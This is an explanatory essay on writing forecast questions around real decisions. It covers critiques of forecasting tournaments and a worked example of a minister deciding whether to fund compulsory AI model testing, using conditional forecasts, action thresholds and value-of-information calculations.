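# Decision-relevant forecasting: writing forecast questions around real choices

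## How tournaments choose their questions, and the case against it

Decision-relevant forecasting means starting with a choice someone has to make and writing questions about the future whose answers could change that choice. A hospital that must decide by June whether to build a new ward would ask forecasters how likely admissions are to exceed the current ward's capacity, rather than asking about whichever disease is in the news. Advocates contrast this approach with forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. They argue that tournaments favour questions that are easy to score, which are seldom the ones a ministry or a company needs answered.

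The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a small British organisation that sells forecasting to decision-makers, is the most outspoken source of this complaint. Michael Story founded it in 2022 after serving as managing director of Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong records. James Newport, a former policy adviser at HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, now runs the centre. His public profile, under the name JamesN, lists projects for the British government and Google DeepMind. Both men sell the alternative they recommend. They also know the trade from the inside, though much of what they report about it comes from private conversations that outsiders cannot check.

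### What forecasters answer, and how organisers score it

A forecast question is a question about the future that forecasters answer with a probability or a number. A typical example is Good Judgment Open's *Will Keir Starmer cease to be the prime minister* (2025), which opened on the company's public tournament site in February 2025 and was about whether Starmer would leave office before 1 October. He did not, so the question closed as "No". The crowd's final forecast was 3%. Every forecast question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding after the event which answer was right. These can be short for a prime minister's departure, but for a war someone has to decide beforehand whether a border skirmish counts and whose report of it to believe.

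A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading rather than from a ranked contest. Enright (2026), in *Prediction markets*, written for Britain's Gambling Commission, describes it as a platform where people trade contracts tied to events. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of $0.60 means that the traders as a group put the chance at about 60%.

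The US intelligence community tried both methods. It launched a market on its classified network in 2010, and from 2010 to 2015 its research agency, IARPA, funded a tournament among research teams. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which found that some volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest and named them superforecasters. The company Good Judgment now draws its superforecasters from the top 2% of its public site, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021).

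Many tournaments grade people with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If Ann gives an event a 30% chance, Ben gives it 33%, and it does not happen, Ann scores 0.30² = 0.090 and Ben scores 0.33² = 0.109. If it does happen, Ben does better, with 0.449 to Ann's 0.490.

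### What makes a question good for a contest

One event is poor evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance was 30%, Ann's expected advantage over Ben is the square of the gap between their forecasts, 0.03² or 0.0009 per question. Luck typically changes the difference between their scores by about thirty times that much. They would have to answer about 3,700 such questions before Ann's lead was two standard errors above zero. Most rivals differ by more than three points, so real contests need fewer questions, but they still need many, on unrelated subjects, with answers that arrive soon and that nobody can dispute.

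*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) sets out these requirements in unusual detail. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, and wanted a large set of questions for comparing language models. Their software agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and kept 1,499 that would resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In the prompts, the researchers pose as an administrator of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, who is planning a tournament "to identify the best forecasters".

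One agent in the system judges quality, and its prompt defines a good forecasting question. The question must be difficult, in the sense that more research should change the forecast. It must also have "high entropy", meaning that the answer is open, that forecasters can expect to learn something before the question resolves, and that two good forecasters could differ by 20 percentage points without either being plainly wrong. Other agents check that the wording is unambiguous and that a machine can look up the result.

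That definition leaves out usefulness to a decision. Bosse and colleagues include "decision-relevant" in a longer list of desirable qualities, but they class it as secondary and remark that usefulness depends on the decision-maker and the context. This is sensible for a benchmark, which has no client. They did want "consequential" questions, and most of the topics are serious, such as regulation, Iran's nuclear programme and court cases. But a serious topic can still yield a question that nobody could act on. Their set includes one on whether at least 19 leaders would attend a summit of Pacific economies, and another on whether Spain's ten-year bond yield would close below France's on the last day of the year.

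Making a question scorable, meaning easy to resolve cleanly and to grade, can move it away from the original question. Bosse and colleagues advise the agent to replace a vague event with a countable part of it. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, it could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is easier to define than "war". They also tell the agent to put quality by their criteria ahead of faithfulness to the original question, and to move any numerical threshold to the point of greatest uncertainty, which may not be the point that matters for the decision. If the hospital with the ward to build runs out of beds at 500 admissions a week, it gains little from a question about 320, even if forecasters are evenly divided over that figure.

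### Story's objections to internal contests

One company's prompts may not represent tournaments in general, but Story's *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, an essay from about the end of 2022, describes the same pressure from the organiser's side. Leaders who have read about superforecasting come to Story wanting a tournament or market of their own, and he nearly always advises against it. He argues that these are games and need players, who want a fair and enjoyable contest and do not necessarily care whether the results are useful. His example of an ideal contest question is whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. The organisation wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Story thinks that ideal contest questions overlap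 a bit with what the organisation wants to know, but not much, and that organisers give up applicability to keep their players, so the organisation becomes more accurate about something it cares less about.

How much a stand-in question loses in usefulness depends on how closely it fits the decision. A missile-defence planner might learn a good deal from a forecast of test flights, while a diplomat choosing between talks and sanctions would learn very little. Story does not count how often tournament questions are as little help as this one would be to the diplomat.

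People with no stake in the Swift Centre have reached similar conclusions. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by a group of forecasters, also advises companies against internal markets, though it allows for exceptions. It lists the difficulty of writing good, informative questions among the likely causes of failure, along with poor technology and social disruption. The reviewers are much more confident that such markets fail to catch on than they are of any explanation. Eli Lifland, who has competed on several platforms, also considers writing questions that bear on important decisions a main bottleneck. He doubts that unwilling decision-makers are the chief obstacle, at least in the philanthropic circles he knows, because he has seen organisations there ask for forecasts and get nothing they could use. He says he spent months forecasting every Metaculus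 question due to resolve within a year and a half, to climb the leaderboard, before deciding that a few deep studies of important questions would have been worth more.

The scoring itself can push people the same way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip any question whose probability is too close to 50%. If her average is 0.16, she can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Yet organisations often most want help with those uncertain questions. Contestants also have an incentive to keep their reasoning private, since sharing it helps their rivals. Nine of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, so readers mostly got a probability without a written rationale. Sempere and Lawsen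 give reasons to distrust contests, but they cover only scoring rules and incentives and do not test Story's claim about which questions get asked.

Story also argues that a system that only answers narrow questions cannot warn of a danger nobody has thought of, because somebody must suspect a problem before they can write a question about it. The best evidence comes from public markets. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch and built Google's current internal market, sorted through about 194,000 markets on the two largest American platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, and judged 6,797 of them potentially useful. He considers tracking risks, such as military strikes or bank failures, the one area where useful forecasts meet a real demand. Even there, he finds that the markets monitor known risks but don't detect new ones, because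 a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders. But a forecast about a danger that specialists have noticed can still warn other people. Schwarz himself learned of COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded.

Story also argues that tournaments mostly produce information about their contestants. The Good Judgment Project is remembered for finding superforecasters and ways to improve accuracy, and he has hardly heard anyone cite its forecasts except as anecdotes about the people who made them. He sees this as a reason to use tournaments for recruitment. He compares them to the ancient Olympics, where a champion wrestler had shown he would be valuable in battle but would have been foolish to fight the Spartans naked and oiled, as he wrestled. He recalls that during the pandemic his superforecaster friends were right early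 about vaccines and masks, mostly on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings. These are successes he remembers, and nobody tracked what the same people got wrong in those chats.

That gap is the strongest reply to the critique. A client who cannot judge a forecaster's reasoning needs another reason to trust the forecaster, and a long record of scored answers provides one. The Swift Centre itself relies on such records. Story's alternative, under the heading "Talking my own book", is to give one large topic to a panel of well-calibrated forecasters, people whose 70% forecasts, for example, come true about 70% of the time. The panel divides the topic into smaller questions, including conditional ones about what would follow from an event, and explains its thinking in writing. But finding well-calibrated forecasters requires first having them answer many clean questions that resolve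 quickly.

Story concedes that contests are also useful when people have strong reasons to mislead, or when fear and anger have distorted their judgment, because a penalty for being wrong deters some bluffers from the start and exposes others over time. He thinks this can justify somewhat off-target questions, for example during a disease outbreak when institutions are protecting themselves.

Story's remaining objections are practical, and some have held up better than others. He says an internal project needs software, a leader, prizes and a great deal of time for writing questions, and he puts the minimum cost at six figures. Tetlock, quoted by Sempere and Lawsen, calls tournament forecasts "remarkably inexpensive". Neither he nor Story estimates what the same money would buy in ordinary analysis. Automation has since reduced the largest expense, question writing, and Bosse and colleagues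 generated their whole question set in six days. Story also says that most people dislike forecasting, so only an employer with something like 100,000 staff can count on finding the hundred or so enthusiasts it needs. Governments are that large, and Samotin and colleagues report that the American intelligence market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. A project that uses AI forecasters does not depend on finding enthusiasts.

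### Newport on wording and accuracy

In April 2026, amid a wider dispute over funding for forecasting, Newport moved the argument from firms to government. He first argues that forecasters spend weeks on resolution criteria and far less time finding out what problems an organisation faces. Senior officials, he says, often do not know which risks they should be looking at, and precise answers to questions they never asked are no use to them. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, also tell him that their users want help finding the right questions more than they want a probability.

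Careful wording still matters, because without it everyone can claim afterwards to have been right. Even careful people fail at it. Bosse and colleagues put the share of Metaculus questions that the site has had to annul at about 8%. Newport's point still holds for the order of the work, since an organisation should know whether missiles matter to its choice before it settles the definition of "missile".

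Newport also objects that officials do not care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than the next. He thinks numbers are valuable because they expose disagreement. Two colleagues who both call an event "likely" may find, once they write down probabilities, that they are 40 points apart, and they can then have a useful conversation about the difference. The example of Ann and Ben partly supports him. The three-point difference between their forecasts can decide a place on a leaderboard, but few ministers would act differently on 33% than on 30%.

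Jason Matheny, speaking as chief executive of the research organisation RAND, takes the opposite view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*. He says the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions, so forecasting individual strategies even one percentage point better would be worth tens of billions. The arithmetic is fair, but it applies to forecasts of how strategies would turn out, which already bear on a decision, and it can't be used to value a similar improvement in forecasting the range of a test missile.

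Newport concedes that a probability must not be wildly wrong, but nobody can check that without scoring forecasts. Asterisk gives the example of a thinly traded Kalshi market that, in late 2021, put a 3% chance on German COVID-19 cases passing 35,000 in the last week of December. The Omicron variant arrived within days and cases passed that threshold, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. Accuracy would have mattered a good deal to an official who had planned around that forecast.

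### Why governments stopped using their platforms

Newport cites the closure of two internal forecasting markets, one run by the British government and one by American intelligence, as evidence that the tournament model has failed. The American closure is well documented. Samotin and colleagues report that funding for the classified market expired in 2020, although its forecasts had proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market.

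The British case is less clear. The government's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries in February 2023, according to INFER (2023), an American programme that worked with it. Newport says the platform has closed but gives no date or reason. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software for "high priority questions", which could mean that the old platform was ending or that officials planned to continue with a new one. INFER was open to the public, so it does not belong on Newport's list. It became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND (2025) still hoped in May 2025 to make the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND has since ended that programme too, keeping a read-only archive.

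Researchers and critics disagree about the cause. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the American platforms. They identified bureaucratic politics as a barrier in 60% of the interviews, a lack of interest in probability estimates in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms were in 48%. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports Tetlock's explanation that the tournaments ended because they had exposed seasoned professionals as inaccurate.

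Story calls forecasters' emphasis on such factors self-serving. He says the leaders who approach him are keen on forecasting, and he still tells them not to set up a contest. But leaders who seek out a forecasting consultant are not a representative sample of officials. The interviews also have a weakness, which helps Story's case. The researchers sorted the replies under five explanations fixed in advance, and none was that the platforms had asked the wrong questions. The closest was lack of interest, and in describing it Samotin and colleagues mention that accurate forecasts may be too narrow or too technical to inform a high-stakes choice. Some of that 56% may therefore reflect Story's complaint.

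The market's last years fit the bureaucratic explanation better than he allows. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside a research agency's mandate. No other office took it on. Government projects often end this way, whatever their merits, but an office that needed those forecasts for a pressing decision would have had a reason to take over the market.

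## From a client's decision to a set of questions

Suppose a minister must decide, in time for a budget on 20 March, whether to fund compulsory testing of AI models before companies release them. A forecasting tournament on the same subject might ask "Will a model pass benchmark X by June?", where a benchmark is a standard set of test problems. The Swift Centre publishes such questions too. In a list for the website UnHerd of things to watch in 2026, Newport (2026) asked whether an AI system would score above 85% on a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. That is a reasonable question for general readers, who have no decision in common, but the minister could fund or refuse the tests whatever the answer. She needs to know how likely untested models are to cause serious harm, and how much of that harm testing would prevent.

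Turning her decision into usable questions takes about seven steps. Newport and Story describe several, and other researchers have tried parts of the rest. The opening step and the overall order are a reconstruction, because the Swift Centre's project accounts begin with a client who already has a topic.

### The decision and the doubts behind it

The client begins by writing down who decides, by when, and between which options. Here the minister is choosing whether to fund compulsory testing or leave it voluntary for another year, and her officials need the forecasts by early March to use them in their advice. Writing this down already rules out some forecasts and options. A forecast that arrives in April is useless, and if the finance ministry has already refused the money, the minister faces a different choice.

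The closest published model for this step comes from business forecasting. Taylor (2025), in *Decision Modeling to Increase Forecast Usability*, proposes that organisations draw a diagram of a decision before building a forecast for it. Boxes stand for decisions, ovals for data, and arrows show which decision needs which input. In his invented example, a retailer checks its stock three working days before the end of each month and keeps ordering too much or too little. Its staff draw how they decide now, then look for the point where a forecast would help. From the diagram, they can work out what to forecast (next month's sales of each product in each shop) and how much of the current month's data they will have when they need the forecast. They can also rerun old orders to see which ones the forecast would have changed.

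Taylor is a consultant who sells decision modelling, and his method suits choices that an organisation makes repeatedly. The minister has no records of making this choice in earlier budgets, but she can still follow his order of work, starting with the decision and using it to set the forecast's subject, date and required accuracy.

Next, the forecasters find out what the client is unsure about. A former analyst, replying to Newport's essay *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, says that clients gain most from digging into a forecaster's assumptions, but that many don't understand their own goals clearly enough to do this. A structured interview can help. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes hour-long interviews that the Forecasting Research Institute held with 24 people, most of them specialists in AI or in risks to human survival. The interviewers asked each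 person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change the answer substantially. Whether such an event will happen is a crux, a smaller question whose answer would change someone's belief about a larger one.

An official could ask the minister what might happen in the next two years to make her regret funding the tests, or regret refusing. Perhaps she worries that developers will stop releasing models in Britain, and that testers will miss important faults. She can also let forecasters add risks her department has missed, as Story does with his panels. A forecaster who has watched other new regulators might point out that Britain has too few qualified testers to hire.

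### Two predictions and five questions

Newport reduces any policy to two predictions: what is likely to happen, and how the intervention will change it. He says policy reports rarely make either explicit, so the writer and the decision-maker misunderstand each other. In the example, the minister's officials should first predict how often newly released models will cause serious harm if the government does nothing new, then how far compulsory testing would reduce that harm and what else it would change. Separating the two predictions may show that advisers who argue about "AI risk" agree about the danger and disagree only about whether tests would catch it.

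The forecasters can now write the subquestions, including at least one conditional question for each option. A conditional question has the form "if X happens or is done, how likely is Y?", and Y has to stay the same across the options or the client cannot compare them. The minister's set might be:

- If the government funds compulsory testing in this budget, how likely is a serious incident involving a newly released model by the end of 2028?
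- If it leaves testing voluntary, how likely is such an incident by the same date?
- If it funds testing, how likely is the new testing body to examine every major model before release in its first year?
- If it funds testing, how likely is at least one large developer to withhold a model from Britain for three months or more?
- If it leaves testing voluntary, how likely are all the large developers to let outside testers in anyway?

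The minister compares the two forecasts about incidents, and the other answers help explain the gap between them. For instance, if the forecasters doubt that the new body could examine every model, they should not expect compulsory testing to prevent many incidents.

### Wording comes last

The resolution criteria need to be settled only after the interview. McCaslin and colleagues thought arguing over definitions would waste the expert's time, so a separate team turned the interview notes into 75 resolvable questions. The team compared several versions of each question, checking when each might resolve the wrong way and how much effort it would demand of forecasters. The final questions were as intricate as any in a tournament. One question, on AI systems taking away people's freedoms, would resolve "yes" if, among other things, such systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's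 population for over a year. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the process was very laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

The minister can manage with less detailed definitions. Everyone answering must understand "serious incident" the same way, so the writers might define it as ten deaths, or £100 million of damage, that an official inquiry blames mainly on an AI model. They don't need to cover the case where two inquiries disagree unless someone's ranking or pay depends on the answer. Strict wording is still worthwhile for any question that will resolve soon enough to test the panel.

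### Answering together

The forecasters and the client's own experts then answer the same questions, each giving a written rationale, and look into any large disagreement. Suppose the department's chief engineer gives an 80% chance that the testing body will examine every major model in its first year, and an outside forecaster gives 40%. Newport considers gaps of this size the most useful. Averaging the two forecasts to 60% would hide the reason for the disagreement. The rationales may show that the engineer assumed the body would be fully staffed, while the forecaster looked up how long other regulators took to recruit. The minister can then ask for a hiring plan before she commits the money.

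*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests another way to trace a disagreement. One person takes another's breakdown of the problem, puts in their own probabilities and recalculates the answer. If the engineer does this with the forecaster's subquestions and still gets 80%, the two can compare inputs until they find the one behind the disagreement. The size of the gap also gives some sense of how uncertain the forecast is, which is partly why Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agreed on the probability of nuclear use and escalation.

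The Swift Centre says it works in this mixed way. Its *Client Case Studies*, a marketing page, describes a project for Metrea Aerospace, whose staff were already studying risks to its business in a volatile region. The centre's forecasters joined them in a temporary "superteam", met them online and in person, and wrote a risk report that, the centre says, let the company plan with greater confidence. Christian Holland of Metrea says the project concerned one of the company's biggest sources of revenue, and praises the forecasters for working out what the probabilities would mean for the business.

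The Swift Centre ran a session for technical experts on behalf of Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk. It taught them some principles of forecasting and gave them calibration exercises before asking for any estimates. This was probably the two-day workshop on North Korea's nuclear programme in February 2024, which the organisers held with the centre's help, according to 38 North's *Using Forecasting Methodologies to Look to the Future of the North Korean* (2024). The workshop covered the production of weapons material, delivery systems and ways to verify a future deal, according to Open Nuclear Network (2025). The last of these, at least, sounds like a choice a negotiator would have to make.

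These accounts come from the centre that sold the work, and include testimonials from satisfied clients. They are decent evidence that experts will work with outside forecasters and find it worthwhile. But the centre gives no probabilities or outcomes for either project, and names no decision that changed as a result. It says that the nuclear estimates informed the response to risk "over the next several years", although less than three years have passed since that workshop.

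### Getting the answer to the minister

The last step is to deliver the result in a form that officials already use. Newport says he worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. A submission to a minister has to pass senior officials and her private office, the staff who control what reaches her desk, and he expects them to send back a raw percentage as too technical. If the number gets through, she may not know what to do with it. He would rather put the reasoning into the ordinary policy memo.

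The minister's memo might therefore say that compulsory testing should roughly halve the chance of a serious incident if the new body can recruit enough testers by autumn, but that her advisers disagree about whether it can. The probabilities and rationales could go in an annex.

Newport counts a better-reasoned memo as a success even when the final advice looks the same. That standard may be fair for a civil servant, whose advice can be right for poor reasons. But it makes failure hard to detect, since almost any client will agree that the discussion was useful.

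### How a conditional forecast can mislead

The forecasts for the minister's pair of questions about incidents could differ for reasons other than the effect of the decision, and careful wording alone does not fix this. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the problem with a play-money market from 2022. The market implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thinks the obvious reading, that a no-fly zone would more than triple the danger, is probably right, but the same numbers could arise if the zone itself did no harm. Declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood, and aggressive leaders might do other dangerous things.

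A conditional forecast gives P(Y given A is chosen), the probability of Y in futures where the decision-maker chooses A. To choose well, she needs P(Y if she makes A happen). The two probabilities differ whenever something that leads her to choose A also affects Y.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. There are 1,000 equally likely futures, and in each the minister receives a secret briefing before the budget. In 200 of them she is told that new models are dangerous, and in the other 800 the briefing is calm. Testing halves the risk of an incident, from 40% to 20% after an alarming briefing and from 10% to 5% after a calm one. She funds testing more often after an alarming briefing.

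| Briefing | Futures with testing | Incidents | Futures without testing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 160 | 32 | 40 | 16 |
| Calm | 40 | 2 | 760 | 76 |
| Total | 200 | 34 (17%) | 800 | 92 (11.5%) |

If the minister funded testing in all 1,000 futures, there would be 80 incidents (8%), and if she never funded it, there would be 160 (16%). But a forecaster who has not seen the briefing and answers both conditional questions perfectly will put the chance of an incident at 17% with testing and 11.5% without, which makes testing look harmful.

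With slightly different numbers, the two conditional forecasts would be equal. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's software, says that nearly identical answers mean the condition does not bear on the outcome. Someone making a choice would be wrong to conclude this, since the forecasts could be equal even if the policy halves the risk. However, the guide directs users to a different tool when they control the condition, because that is a causal question.

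The economist Robin Hanson, who has long advocated using conditional markets to make decisions, accepts that the problem exists but thinks it can be avoided. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* explains that the bias arises only when new information appears after people forecast and someone then decides on the basis of it. His *Decision Selection Bias* recommends telling forecasters what the decision-maker knows, or letting insiders forecast too, and making clear when the decision will be made. This works in the example, because forecasters who had read the alarming briefing would correctly say 20% with testing and 40% without.

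Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, is less hopeful and recommends treating conditional forecasts like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically. A decision-maker can share a briefing more easily than a full account of her temperament. But a client with a panel has a simpler remedy than a market does. She can ask the forecasters to imagine that a coin toss will decide whether she funds the tests, so that her choice reveals nothing about the state of the world. Hanson and Dynomight both accept that real randomisation removes the bias. Imagining a coin toss at least gets the forecasters to answer the right question, though it can't make their answers checkable.

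The same caution applies to cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their interviews to cause extinction, so an event that would raise an expert's estimate may be a good warning sign but not something a government should try to prevent.

### Only one option gets tried

If the minister funds the tests, nobody will learn what would have happened without them, so the forecast for voluntary testing never resolves. Markets deal with this by cancelling all trades on the options not taken, but *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) warns that traders may then misreport their beliefs to sway the decision.

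Even honest profit-seeking can distort the prices. Hanson recounts an experiment by Bolton Bailey with two coins, in which the organiser would flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel bets on the other. Coin A had a 60% chance of heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always landed heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. Traders knew they would learn which kind of coin B was a day before the market closed, and they bid B far above A. A bet on B was nearly safe, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the bets on it would be cancelled and traders would get their money back. But anyone who had to pick a coin at the start should have picked A, because it was slightly more likely to land heads.

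One solution is to choose at random some of the time. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this for forecasts about which scientific results will hold up, when researchers can repeat only a few of the studies. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the organisers multiply the payoffs on the selected ones by 20, so forecasters have reason to take every study seriously. A minister can hardly choose national policy at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that random choice sometimes forces the decision-maker to take an option that everyone expects to be worse, and that making random choices rare makes the payoffs erratic. It recommends forecasting observable proxies instead, so that experts can be scored whichever option is chosen.

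For the minister, that means adding short-run indicators to the question about 2028. Before the budget, the panel could also forecast whether at least three of the five largest developers will let outside testers examine a model by September, and whether those testers will report a serious fault the developer had missed. Both questions can resolve under either policy. McCaslin and colleagues use the same idea over longer periods, suggesting the average global temperature in 2040 as an indicator for a question about deaths and displacement from climate change by 2100. A good score on the indicators is a reason to trust a forecaster on the larger question, but a weak one if knowing how developers behave doesn't help much in understanding how accidents happen.

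### Forecasts that change the outcome, and clients who want a particular answer

A forecast that prompts action can make itself false. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) mentions research on "performative" predictions, which influence the events they describe, as when voters respond to an election forecast. If a panel warns of a 16% chance of an incident under voluntary testing, the minister responds by funding compulsory testing, and no incident occurs, someone will call the warning a false alarm. The panel can guard against this by stating the policy each forecast assumes. The 16% then no longer applies once the minister acts, and anyone grading the panel should use its forecast for compulsory testing. Stating the policy doesn't help if the warning itself frightens developers into taking more care, so the panel should also say whether its figure allows for that reaction.

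The client may also steer the questions towards an answer she already prefers. A minister who wants to fund testing could ask only about incidents and leave out the models that developers might withhold from Britain. Or she could define an incident so broadly that one is almost certain. The advice would then be slanted even if the forecasters estimated every probability honestly. The analyst who replied to Newport has seen employers do something similar, pressing competent forecasters to publish reports that were technically valid but misleading.

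A sensible precaution is to let an opponent of the policy add questions before anybody sees a forecast, and to ask about the same costs and benefits under both options. The minister should also write down beforehand which answers would change her mind. If she cannot think of any, the panel can only support a decision she has already made.

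## Testing whether an answer could change the choice

To say which answers would change her mind, the minister must first work out how likely a serious incident has to be for compulsory testing to be worth its cost. That probability is her action threshold, the point at which her best option changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing costs £20 million, including any business Britain loses when developers withhold their models, that a serious incident would cost £100 million, and that testing would halve the chance of one.

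Let p be the chance of an incident if testing stays voluntary. The expected cost, in millions of pounds, is 100p if testing stays voluntary and 20 + 50p if it becomes compulsory. The two are equal when 50p = 20, so her threshold is 40%.

Her advisers currently put p at 30%. At that figure voluntary testing costs £30 million and compulsory testing costs £35 million, so she should leave it voluntary. If a better forecaster persuades them to raise p to 33%, the costs become £33 million and £36.5 million, and her choice stays the same. A move from 39% to 41% would change her choice, but she would gain only £0.5 million by switching, because the two options cost almost the same near the threshold.

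A researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, shares Newport's view of such small differences. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher says they know of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%. Matheny's exception for very costly decisions still applies.

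### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone expects to do by learning an answer before choosing. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gives the example of a construction company that is bidding for a contract and deciding how much to pay a spy who can reveal the lowest rival bid. The company first calculates its expected profit from the best bid it could make without the spy. It then calculates the expected profit from its best bid for each figure the spy might report, and averages these profits, weighted by how likely each figure is. The difference between this average and the first profit is the most it should pay.

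The minister can do the same for two questions that will resolve by the end of February, before her budget. The first is whether outside testers will find a serious fault in any of the models they are now examining, which her advisers think is 75% likely. A fault would raise their estimate of p to 38%, and a clean result would lower it to 6%. The second is whether a large developer will withdraw from voluntary testing, which they think is 20% likely. A withdrawal would raise p to 50%, and if none withdraws, p would fall to 25%.

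Both pairs of figures average to 30%: 0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 6 = 30, and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30. They have to, because if the advisers expected the news to raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | p afterwards | Cost if voluntary (£m) | Cost if compulsory (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found | 75% | 38% | 38 | 39 |
| No fault found | 25% | 6% | 6 | 23 |
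| Developer withdraws | 20% | 50% | 50 | 45 |
| All developers stay | 80% | 25% | 25 | 32.5 |

Voluntary testing is cheaper whatever the testers find, so the answer about faults is worth nothing to her. A withdrawal would change her decision, because she would then spend £20 million on compulsory testing to prevent £25 million of expected damage, and be £5 million better off. The chance of a withdrawal is 20%, so learning before the budget whether one will happen is worth 0.2 × (£25 million − £20 million) = £1 million, which is the most she should pay for it.

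The same method gives an upper limit on the value of all forecasting of incidents. If a clairvoyant could tell her whether an incident would happen under voluntary testing, the answer would have a 30% chance of being "yes". If it were, she would spend £20 million to prevent £50 million of expected damage. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 0.3 × (50 − 20) = £9 million to her.

The minister can't learn by March whether an incident will happen by 2028, but she can commission a panel to estimate the probability and use that estimate in place of the answer. The estimate is worth paying for only if there is a reasonable chance that it will be above 40%.

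### An informative question can still be useless

Some researchers use "value of information" for something else, the expected fall in uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and zero when the answer is certain. At the advisers' current 30% it is 0.881 bits. To see how much uncertainty a question removes, one averages the entropy left after each possible answer and subtracts the result from 0.881:

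- Faults: 0.75 × H(0.38) + 0.25 × H(0.06) = 0.75 × 0.958 + 0.25 × 0.327 = 0.800, a fall of 0.081 bits.
- Withdrawal: 0.2 × H(0.50) + 0.8 × H(0.25) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.849, a fall of 0.032 bits.

By this measure the question about faults is two and a half times as informative as the question about withdrawal, but only the question about withdrawal can change the minister's choice. A tournament contestant, unlike the minister, would rather learn about faults, because that would lower the contestant's expected Brier score on the incident question from 0.210 to 0.191, while learning about withdrawals would lower it only to 0.200.

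### The search for cruxes

Research on finding good cruxes has mostly measured changes in belief. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 that they expected to change their beliefs the most. Their measure accounted for how likely each event was, because an event that would transform someone's view is a poor crux if it will almost certainly not happen.

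*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a critical essay, rates this project above others for explaining what lies behind people's forecasts, but its author still could not use the cruxes to update a model of the world. Whether a changed forecast would alter a decision also depends on the action threshold. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, should still not take a precaution that is worth taking only above 5%. If the precaution is worth taking above 0.1%, both groups should already support it.

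*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find informative cruxes. The researchers gave eight models the same recent news articles about each of 293 Polymarket questions and asked each model to write one crux per question that would resolve within a set period of up to 30 days. A separate AI system then determined whether and when each crux had resolved. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average in the 24 hours after, and gave higher scores to larger changes in belief. They could not value any single crux this way, because nobody sees how the market would have reacted to the opposite answer. But averaged over many cruxes, the scores estimate the expected fall in entropy, provided that prices reflect sound beliefs and that the cruxes caused the price changes.

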